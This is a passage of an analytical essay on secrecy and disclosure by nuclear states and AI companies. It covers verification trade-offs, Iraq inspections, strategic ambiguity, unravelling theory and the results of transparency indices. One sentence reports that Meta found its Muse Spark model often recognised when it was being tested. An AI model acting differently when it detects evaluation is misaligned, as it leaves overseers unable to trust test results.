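Inspections that raised it only to 7.5, at B's expense, would allow a deal if A also detected about 24 per cent of attempts. Inspections that raised it to 9 would push the left-hand side to 10.52 and rule out a deal. The condition does not contain τ, so this would hold even if the inspectors caught every violation. If openness gave A no military advantage, the model implies that the two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

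The damage an inspection does depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making it into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and in many countries they are civilian. Making a bomb is small-scale work that could take place at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more of a country's other secrets to rule it out.

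### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but American intelligence could not provide it. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

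Thorough inspections in Iraq would have had to cover Saddam's palaces and the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected his life. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites, and in captured recordings Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

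Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. This goes too far, because a deal also needs a reward for complying. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied with its weapons obligations. So even if inspections had posed no threat to Saddam, Iraq had reason to doubt that it would gain anything by accepting them.

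Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. The British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped, as the Allies knew from supervising Germany's disarmament after 1919, but Britain did not want foreigners to see how far its stocks of war material had fallen. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

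During the Cold War, negotiators could sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the first strategic arms agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easier to count. The missiles covered by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces were mobile, so satellites were not enough to verify compliance. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such visits to its own factories. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a Soviet plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

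The 1987 treaty is the most persuasive of these cases because the same two governments reached agreement over the same missiles once they found a less revealing way to inspect them. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, and he might have accepted more intrusive inspections than earlier Soviet leaders, whichever method was used. The British and American evidence is also strong because much of it comes from internal papers, and officials had less reason to invent a security objection in a secret memorandum than in a speech.

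### Does the theory explain silence without a deal?

Most nuclear outsiders are not negotiating over any limits. Coe and Vaynman address this situation in the online appendix to their article. They argue that a state with no deal in prospect stays closed because openness would weaken its position in a conflict and its rival would offer nothing in return. The state is not trying to hide a build-up, since its rival already expects one.

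This explains why states hide information that would help an attacker, such as the coordinates of missile sites. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state will reveal anything that strengthens its position, with or without a deal. Russia's announcement of its cruise missile's long flight and France's publicity for its new submarine missile fit that assumption.

The theory does much less to explain why governments hide the size of their stockpiles. If publishing a fact would make no difference to a conflict, the model gives a state no reason to publish or conceal it, and the appendix assumes that an indifferent state does not publish. That assumption cannot explain why the United States published its total for years, or why Britain stopped doing so.

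The model also leaves out allies, voters and every rival except one. It assumes that A may not know whether B is trying to arm, but that both states know how a conflict between them would turn out. It therefore can't explain the behavior of a state that benefits because others overestimate its strength.

### Secret capabilities that states choose to reveal

Some weapons and intelligence methods stop working once the enemy understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these clandestine capabilities and contrasts them with a new tank, which still works after it has been paraded. An army that can disable enemy missiles through a software flaw cannot deter anyone with that ability while keeping it secret, but if the army demonstrates it, the enemy may fix the flaw.

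Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020), argues that governments are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the adversary would struggle to counter it. Long explained the reasoning in an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). A government should keep a capability most secret if it has no substitute and the enemy could quickly fix the weakness it exploits, but can reveal one if it has several alternatives and the fix would take years.

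In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet Union would find a countermeasure. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow, gave the secret away. The Soviet navy then developed longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay in protected waters near home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find them, and admirals discussed it openly in Congress because they had become confident that Soviet shipyards could not soon build submarines quiet enough to escape detection.

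Long thinks that revealing a secret capability is most useful in long peacetime competition. A government that reveals one in a crisis may win a short reprieve before the enemy repairs the weakness and revives the dispute. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, see more use for it in a crisis. They write that a state might reveal a secret capability to avoid direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

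*Correspondence* (2020), a reply by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, discusses the risk that revealed technology will spread, which is separate from the risk that a rival will develop a countermeasure. A rival that cannot defend itself against a new weapon may still try to build one, and knowing that the idea works can save it years of failed experiments. Other states may also learn that it works, including some the government was not trying to impress.

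Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a government can show what a weapon does while withholding how it works. China's navy displays modern destroyers that resemble American ones, but outsiders cannot tell how well the ships' electronics perform. Holmes also warns that extreme secrecy can make a weapon less effective, because crews who never practise with it in realistic conditions may use it badly.

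This work helps explain why armies withhold the error rates of targeting software, but not why states withhold warhead totals, since knowing how many warheads exist does not let a rival make them useless.

### When a weak state gains from doubt

A state may also hide how strong it is because it is weak. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small state that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction and a big power deciding whether to attack it. The small state first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power's leader may be a dove who would not attack, a hawk who would attack regardless, or an opportunist who would attack only if the small state was unarmed.

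If inspections always reveal whether a small state is armed, every opportunist attacks it when it is unarmed, so it tries to arm. Without inspections, opportunists have to guess and the more cautious ones hold back, so an unarmed state gets some protection without paying for weapons. That protection can make the small state less likely to arm if weapons are expensive, but not so expensive that it would never try to get them. The big power may therefore be better off not insisting on inspections.

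Ambiguity also harms the small state, because some bolder opportunists will attack an armed state that full disclosure would have protected. Suppose that the weapons programme has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that an attack does the small state 10 units of harm if it is unarmed and 6 if it is armed. If doubt deters 20 per cent of possible leaders from attacking an unarmed state, it prevents an average of 0.5 × 0.2 × 10, or 1 unit of harm. If it also leads 10 per cent to attack an armed state by mistake, it adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.3 units, so the small state still gains from doubt. It would lose if only 10 per cent were cautious and 30 per cent were bold, because doubt would then prevent 0.5 units of harm and add 0.9.

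In the model, armed states as well as unarmed ones may stay silent about their weapons, because the big power may suspect that a state which reveals its weapons would also share them with terrorists. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel 2015) shows that a state can also have reason to be ambiguous when it has two enemies, one that would attack if the state looked weak and another that would strike first if the state seemed to be growing strong.

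Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which Saddam told close colleagues that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because doing so might encourage an attack. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation and say that no evidence supports it. The pattern of obstruction favours their view, since Iraq mostly blocked inspectors near Saddam's own security apparatus, while a leader who only wanted to create doubt could have blocked them anywhere. Still, a leader can fear assassination and also see some use in a bluff. *Cheater's Dilemma* examines the Iraqi leadership's difficulty in deciding how much to disclose after it had already cheated, since a full confession would have confirmed its earlier lies.

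Baliga and Sjöström's model fits Israel's refusal to acknowledge its weapons better than France's refusal to say how many it has, because the model concerns doubt about whether a state is armed, and nobody doubts that France is. North Korea has moved from Israel's position to France's. Its vice foreign minister once told visiting American scientists that if North Korea confirmed it had nuclear weapons, the United States might act against it. North Korea now parades its missiles, presumably because it thinks its arsenal is large enough to deter an attack.

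### Allies and officials

A government may want to withhold information from its allies as well as its rivals. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked. In 1933, British ministers worried that inspections would show the French that this promise was worth very little. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Publishing Britain's military figures would have damaged the alliance even if Germany had never read them.

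Alliances can also give a state reason to stay silent about weapons it does not own. Belgium and the Netherlands do not confirm that they host American nuclear bombs, which many of their voters oppose. If the United States published a list of the bases that store them, it would start an argument in its allies' parliaments.

Inside a government, secrecy is often the easiest choice. Green and Long describe how the United States protects its most sensitive work through "special access programs", which only a few people are allowed to know about. Very few officials can see all of them, and those who can are senior and busy. Someone who knows about one programme may therefore be unable to judge whether revealing it would endanger another. Officials can also expect blame for releasing a harmful number, but rarely for leaving a harmless one classified. When every new stockpile total needs its own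 declassification decision, as in the United States, a government can stop publishing without anyone making much of a case for secrecy.

Military suppliers have reasons both to publicize their work and to keep it secret. In the International Security interview, Ernest Herold, a former NATO official who had also worked for IBM, said companies want to promote their products but usually protect a government client's secrets because they want its future business. Start-ups need to impress investors and recruits as well as military customers, and Chapman (2025), in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?*, worries that newer firms from Silicon Valley disclose too much.

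### Why AI companies keep quiet

A company that publishes a successful method helps competitors who did not pay for the research. When DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, other researchers reproduced parts of the method within weeks. Four months earlier, OpenAI had hidden the full reasoning of its own reasoning model, o1, from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A rival could have used that text to train its own model, a technique called distillation.

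American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that publishes a method loses that protection. This gives some weight to xAI's objection to California's law on training data. The objection is stronger against disclosing the exact proportions of each source than against disclosing a list of broad categories.

Copyright gives firms another reason to be vague about their training data. In February 2023, Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the sources listed in its paper on the first Llama model. Several authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, sued that July and used the paper as evidence. Later that month, Meta said in its Llama 2 paper only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. The lawsuit may not have caused this change, since Meta had probably written most of the paper by then,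 but the legal risk of publishing another detailed list was clear. Meta won a ruling in the case in June 2025. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a separate case over pirated books.

Firms can also lose secrets to theft. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on an online forum, argues that spying can make AI more dangerous by narrowing the leading developer's advantage, which might otherwise give it time to work on safety. But it also warns that secrecy, the obvious defence, can make AI systems more opaque. Much depends on what a company keeps secret, because a thief would get a lot of help from a model's weights but very little from a list of the dangers the company tested for.

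Companies may also fear that a published figure will bring regulation. A developer that announces it used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model reveals that the model is above the European threshold. An honest developer gains little by hiding the figure, because it has to notify the European Commission anyway. But the figure can also influence future laws. Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models supported the lower threshold it wanted, whereas a company that opposed such rules would have had reason to withhold its figures. Companies seldom admit to this motive, so the evidence for it is circumstantial.

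Vague promises are also legally safer for a company, because an exact danger threshold gives critics a way to show that it released a model in breach of its own policy. American export controls give Chinese developers another reason to disclose little. DeepSeek could name the H800 chips it used for V3 because Nvidia had designed them to comply with the original limits, although the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023. A developer that had obtained banned chips would be unlikely to publish how many it had.

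### Which of the states' reasons apply to companies?

The transparency–security trade-off applies to companies in a milder form. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also see the company's software, data and plans for the next model. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* argues that monitoring is harder when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, and reveals more when the technology is part of many other activities. AI has both problems, since the same chips can train a weapons model or a shopping assistant, and the computers an inspector would check also hold a company's most valuable secrets.

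Companies, however, have less to lose from disclosure than states do. A competitor that learns about a training run may take some customers, but it cannot use the information to quickly destroy the company. Companies can also give a regulator information that they keep from the public. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off for states if it reported only whether each side was complying, but both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. An American or European company can at least sue a regulator that leaks its secrets, but a Chinese company may trust a foreign regulator much less.

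Green and Long's reasoning applies almost unchanged to companies. AI developers publish test scores, which impress customers, and hide their methods, which rivals could copy. A developer takes less risk in describing its method if reproducing it requires a huge number of chips. A developer that is behind the leaders also takes less risk, because it has fewer secrets they would want.

Baliga and Sjöström's account of a weak state applies poorly to AI companies, since companies do not usually attack a competitor because it has a bad model. A struggling company may have a reason to be vague because investors and customers may leave, but a theory of deterrence isn't needed to explain why it hides bad news. Copyright suits have no close equivalent for nuclear powers, since no court could make Russia pay damages for publishing its warhead total.

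### Secrecy that hides weakness or avoids blame

Critics of official secrecy reply that people in charge often invoke "security" to protect their own comfort. The Soviet military, for example, had long resisted inspections, arguing that they would expose its strengths and weaknesses. In the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that the military was mostly protecting its bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The leadership agreed to the inspections then under discussion, which might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power.

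Hiding weakness can be a good reason for secrecy. An enemy could have exploited Britain's empty depots in 1932, and the Admiralty said that Britain could accept such low stocks only while other countries did not know about them. But the secrecy also protected the ministers who had let the stocks run down, because voters could not object to a shortage they did not know about. The officials who keep such a secret may not be the best judges of which purpose matters more.

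Disclosure depends partly on whether a rival would learn anything new that it could use. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. This revealed something about American eavesdropping, but Green and Long note that the method was not unique and that Soviet air defences would have found it slow and expensive to change their communications. The United States accepted a small intelligence loss to put the blame on Moscow, but it was less forthcoming about the Minab school strike, for which it was itself to blame.

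The same question applies to companies, and the answer differs for training recipes and safety tests. A competitor could use a training recipe to build a better model, so a company has a legitimate commercial reason to withhold it. But a competitor would gain almost nothing from learning that the company had never tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Trade secrecy is also a poor excuse for not publishing a safety framework. Mistral has not published one, and it did not offer that excuse when it criticised the AI Safety Index. Meta's admission that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested was bad publicity, but it did not help anyone copy the model.

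## Does reputation make outsiders disclose?

Meta published its finding about Muse Spark even though it was bad publicity. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the theory of unravelling in 1981. The theory implies that such disclosures should be normal, because people who know that a company holds some fact will take its silence as bad news. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime. A careful buyer will wonder which comparisons the salesman left out.

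### Unravelling with numbers

Suppose the quality of safety testing at a group of AI developers is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If a developer discloses its score, the public believes it. The public assumes that every silent developer has the average score of the silent group.

If only developers above 80 disclosed, the silent ones would average 40, so everyone between 40 and 80 would gain by disclosing. The silent average would then fall to 20, so developers between 20 and 40 would disclose too, and so on towards zero. Developers below some cut-off *T* can keep staying silent only if a developer exactly at *T* does equally well either way. That developer gets *T* by disclosing and *T*/2 by staying silent, which are equal only when *T* is zero.

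Real companies and governments often stay silent, so later economists looked for the assumption that was wrong. Smith reviews the main answers in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure has a cost *c*, which might be an auditor's fee or the sales a company loses when a competitor reads the disclosure. A developer at the cut-off *T* does equally well by disclosing, which yields *T* − *c*, or staying silent, which yields *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. With a cost of 10, everyone below 20 stays silent. With a cost of 25, everyone below 50 does, and with a cost of 50, nobody discloses.

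The developers in Verrecchia's model would be better off as a group if they could all commit to not disclosing. Disclosure changes which developers have a good reputation but not the average reputation. If each developer loses 10 points by disclosing, four-fifths of them still disclose, and the group loses an average of 8 points per member. Firms in an industry may therefore not much mind when disclosure stops being common practice.

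Ronald Dye's model of 1985 has no disclosure cost, but some actors have nothing to show and cannot prove it. Suppose that this is true of half the developers, perhaps because they never ran the tests. If they are otherwise ordinary, their quality averages 50, and developers with poor results can hide among them. The cut-off again equals the average for everyone who is silent:

*T* = (50 + *T*²/200) ÷ (1 + *T*/100)

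The 50 in the numerator comes from the developers with nothing to show. The other term comes from the fraction *T*/100 of the rest that fall below the cut-off, whose average is *T*/2. Solving for *T* gives a cut-off of about 41. Roughly 71 per cent of all developers stay silent, though fewer than a third of those are hiding anything. If only one developer in ten had nothing to show, the cut-off would drop to about 24, and the other developers below it would still stay silent.

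Dye's case fits AI developers quite well, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a silent company disliked a test result or never ran the test. But it may understate the risk to a company of staying silent, since the public could reasonably think that a company that never tests is worse than average.

Neither model explains why a company would publish bad news. Smith notes that managers do this more often than such models predict, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they delay. Either motive could apply to Meta, which also had to consider California's new disclosure law.

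### Why the argument fails for arsenals

Nobody doubts that the French government knows how many warheads it has, so its silence cannot be mistaken for having nothing to disclose. Unravelling fails for arsenals mainly because a government usually cannot prove what it discloses. An auditor checks a company's published accounts, and shareholders can sue if the figures are false, but a government that announces 600 warheads has no equivalent unless it admits inspectors. A suspicious rival may find the announcement no more convincing than silence.

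It is also unclear whether a high or a low warhead total would help a state's reputation. A seller always wants buyers to think its product is good, but a nuclear-armed state may want its enemies to think it is strong and the other members of the NPT to think it is restrained. Both audiences would see the same published total.

Looking strong can also provoke a rival. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm may lead someone else to harm it, and in some outcomes the firm discloses only moderate values. To apply this to states, suppose their strength ranges evenly from 0 to 100 and each gains as many points as the strength others believe it has. But if a rival believes a state's strength is above 70, it starts a build-up that reduces that gain by 60 points. In one stable outcome, only states between about 47 and 70 disclose. Weaker states stay silent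 to hide their weakness, and stronger ones to avoid the build-up. The silent states average about 47, which is too low to alarm the rival. Full disclosure is also stable in this example if the rival assumes any silent state is very weak, so the theory alone can't predict what states will do.

The United States does not fit the silent outcome, because it published its total for years while it had one of the two largest arsenals. Another model that Smith discusses, by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, may explain why. In that model, a company gains less by hiding good news from a potential competitor that will probably enter the market anyway. Similarly, Russia was likely to keep a large arsenal whatever the United States published, so American officials had little reason to fear that publishing the total would provoke it.

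Finally, analysts publish estimates, so the public does not have to assume the worst about a silent state. Kristensen and Korda, for example, estimate that China has 620 warheads. If that figure is about right, China's silence does its reputation little extra damage.

### Grading AI developers

AI developers come closer to the conditions for unravelling, since they need a good reputation with customers, investors and recruits. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, publicly grades them on disclosure. Its 100 yes-or-no questions cover the resources that went into a company's flagship model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and what happens after release. A company earns a point for each question it answers adequately in public, even if the answer reflects badly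 on it. Two researchers mark every answer separately, and the company can then contest its marks.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked 19 developers to answer all the questions, and 14 did. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) counted 233 pieces of information that the developers had not made public before. These added about 14 points to the average score.

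Some of the new facts were substantial. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 74 days, using 8.2 × 10²³ operations and 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. But Writer reported 910,000 chip-hours, while 1,024 chips running for 74 days would total about 1.8 million. The larger number fits the operations better, because the smaller one would mean that the chips had run at about 80 per cent of their nominal speed, which large training runs rarely reach. Writer's figures were still much more informative than silence, because outsiders could check them and find the discrepancy.

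The companies gave up very little by disclosing other new facts. Several said they had not used outside workers to prepare their data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about the detection of AI-generated content, and its score rose by one point.

The 2024 results suggest that many companies had kept quiet partly because nobody had asked. They are weaker evidence that a bad grade changes behaviour. If it did, companies graded in 2023 should have done better than newcomers, but they scored only about one point higher. The comparison is imperfect because every company in the 2024 edition had agreed to take part, and the newcomers could read the 2023 questions before answering.

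Bommasani and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from an earlier study of face recognition, where public criticism seems to have worked better. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that face-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the systems again about a year later, all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had gaps about as large as those first found in the other three. But the criticised companies had a commercial reason to make their products more accurate, and outsiders could test the products without asking for information.

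### The fall in 2025

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only seven of the 23 companies its researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports. That was 30 per cent, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. One company that declined did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The researchers used public sources to compile reports for six more companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had submitted their own in 2024.

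| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Signed |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Signed |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Not signed |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Signed |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Signed |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Signed |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Signed |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Not signed |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Refused |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Not signed |
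| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Signed |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Not signed |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | One chapter |

The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies changed. The nine companies in both editions fell only from an average of 55 to 49. Most of the rest of the decline occurred because the index covered different companies. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, and the four that joined in 2025 averaged under 22.

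Fifty-five of the 100 questions were also new in 2025, and only nine stayed the same. Many of the others became stricter. A company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained the model to have. A few became easier. For example, a company now had to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data. A company's score could therefore fall even if it published as much as before.

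Some companies stopped disclosing particular facts, which is better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its compute figure and the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not do so in 2025. Meta said it trained an earlier model on 16,000 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total chip-hours but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report. Meta's score fell by 29 points, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the drop to such reductions in disclosure.

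Among the six companies that appeared in every edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. A high rank evidently did not give either company enough reason to keep disclosing as much.

### Who gains from a good grade?

The five largest American developers in the index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. That would explain the clustering, though it might also be because all five face similar lawsuits and competitors. Unravelling would require the best of them to disclose more to stand out, which would press the next best to do the same.

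Business customers seem to influence disclosure more than public rankings do. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell AI to other companies. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the developer made it. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39, so business customers do not always get this much openness, and perhaps do not always demand it.

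In 2025, only IBM and Writer disclosed how many operations their final training runs used. Both had less to lose by disclosing this than the leading developers did. IBM said its model cost about $10 million in total, including only $2 million for the main training run, so its figures would not help anyone build a frontier model. Wan and colleagues find that the companies whose models probably used the most compute are also the most secretive about it. Google explained that exact figures, combined with other details of a model, could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary.

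In Verrecchia's terms, Google and Anthropic are saying that their disclosure costs are high. Outsiders can't check this, and the explanation is more persuasive for compute than for some other subjects. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do before release, but only four published tests of the risks. Ability results help to sell a model, while a warning about risks may help someone who later sues the company. None of the 13 disclosed how far a model's training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its abilities, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. If buyers punished silence, a developer with very little overlap should have been eager to disclose it.

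Companies that had signed the EU's code, including xAI, scored an average of 11 points more than the others, or about 4 points more if IBM is excluded. The code cannot have caused much of this gap because it came out in July 2025, when the researchers were already scoring the companies. The gap more likely reflects the kinds of company that chose to sign.

The index also penalises non-disclosure unevenly. The researchers published low scores for xAI and Midjourney, which had not submitted reports, but gave no score to Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part. Refusing therefore spared those three companies the risk of a low published score.

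Grading produced some new information even in 2025. After the companies saw their initial marks, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 19 questions, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. Some of these changes only explained more clearly what the companies had already published. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for those that left the work to the researchers, but the companies that agreed to write reports were probably already more open.

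A 2026 edition of the index does not seem to have appeared by early December. In mid-October, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition as the latest. The index therefore cannot yet show whether California's law or European enforcement has reversed the decline. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported little sign of a recovery in the Future of Life Institute's more recent index.

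### Promises to the White House

A company that has made a public promise has more to lose from silence, because people know what to ask about. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could and could not do.

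In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed about 76 per cent of the time, a lower rate than for the transparency index, largely because the White House had worded the commitments vaguely. One, for instance, was to "empower" trust and safety teams.

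The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta and Amazon each got 67, and Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues think the first group's existing business practices probably suited the commitments better. If so, much of what the companies did to meet their commitments may be work they would have done anyway.

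Companies scored lowest on the promise to protect model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 had published no adequate evidence that they were keeping it. They may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company with excellent security would have scored zero if it had published nothing about it. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect.

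Companies may plausibly withhold such details for security, but they can still disclose some information. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and OpenAI and Microsoft described in general terms how they restrict access to weights. By the 2025 transparency index, eight of the 13 companies it covered had disclosed how they protected their flagship models. Wan and colleagues say the index itself prompted some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different groups of companies, so the rise may be smaller than it appears.

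Some high scores in the White House study were generous too. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of them made no models that produced either, and Wang and colleagues counted those companies as having kept the promise. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 per cent. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

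OpenAI came first in this study but scored only 35 on the transparency index a few months later. IBM got 53 per cent in the study and 95 on the index. OpenAI publishes much about safety testing, which the White House had asked for, but little about how it builds its models. A company can therefore have a reputation for openness with one audience while disclosing little to another.

The White House never set up a way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show a company had kept them, and that companies publish a report on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing. Such reports would make it easier to notice when a company discloses nothing, and would let researchers separate changes a company made because of its promise from things it was already doing.

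### Has shaming moved a state?

Governments may care what voters and other governments think of them, even though they have no customers to lose. Evidence from human rights suggests that public criticism has mixed effects. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 and found that governments criticized for abuses often reduced some kinds and continued or even increased others. A state could respond to pressure for military transparency in the same way, by publishing something harmless and keeping the important facts secret.

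France's nuclear tests in the Pacific are a well-documented case of an outsider under pressure. France never joined the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. From 1966 it tested weapons in the air above Mururoa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand sent a warship carrying a cabinet minister towards the test area. France refused to take part in the case and carried on testing.

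In 1974, the French president and other officials announced that France would move its nuclear tests underground after that year's series. The International Court of Justice ruled in December that these public statements legally bound France, so the court had nothing left to decide. France has not tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since.

The pressure probably contributed to this decision, but other causes may have mattered as much. France already knew how to test underground because it had done so in Algeria in the 1960s, and it had elected a new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in May 1974.

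Criticism had much less effect on what France disclosed. In July 1974, fallout from a test called Centaure reached Tahiti, the most populous island in French Polynesia, and the authorities did not warn the inhabitants. In 2021 *Moruroa Files*, an investigation by the French news organisation Disclose with researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, argued from declassified military documents that the government had greatly underestimated how much radiation people had received. A few months later, 47 years after Centaure, President Macron said in Tahiti that France owed French Polynesia a debt, and promised to open the archives except for information that could help others build nuclear weapons.

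France's accusers, Australia and New Zealand, measured radioactive fallout at their own monitoring stations, so they would soon have known if France had broken its promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. They had no comparable way to find out what the French military had recorded in Tahiti.

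## How much can others find out without consent?

Australia and New Zealand could measure French fallout because the wind carried it to them. A warhead in a storage bunker gives off no such evidence, so analysts estimate an undisclosed arsenal by studying things that are harder to hide, such as the plants that make the explosive material and the missiles that would carry the weapons.

### From uranium to warheads

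Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. To work out how many warheads a state could have built, an analyst estimates how much of each material it has produced, subtracts what it has lost or used in tests, and divides the rest by the amount in one warhead. The analyst then compares the result with the missiles and aircraft available to carry the warheads, with satellite images, and with anything officials have leaked.

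Albright (2023), in *North Korean Nuclear Weapons Arsenal*, assumes that from 2015 onwards North Korea had 7,000 to 10,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. Only 3,000 to 4,000 were at the known plant at Yongbyon. The rest were at one or two secret plants, and Albright limits their number using evidence of North Korean purchases abroad that several governments had uncovered. The evidence on plutonium is better, because satellites can show when the small reactor at Yongbyon is running and international inspectors used to work there.

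On these assumptions, North Korea had made about 1,770 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium and 63 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 2022. Albright subtracts 30 per cent of the uranium and 20 per cent of the plutonium to allow for processing losses, scrap, reserves and material still moving between plants. A simple uranium bomb takes 15 to 25 kilograms, and a plutonium bomb about 3.5. With middle values, the calculation is:

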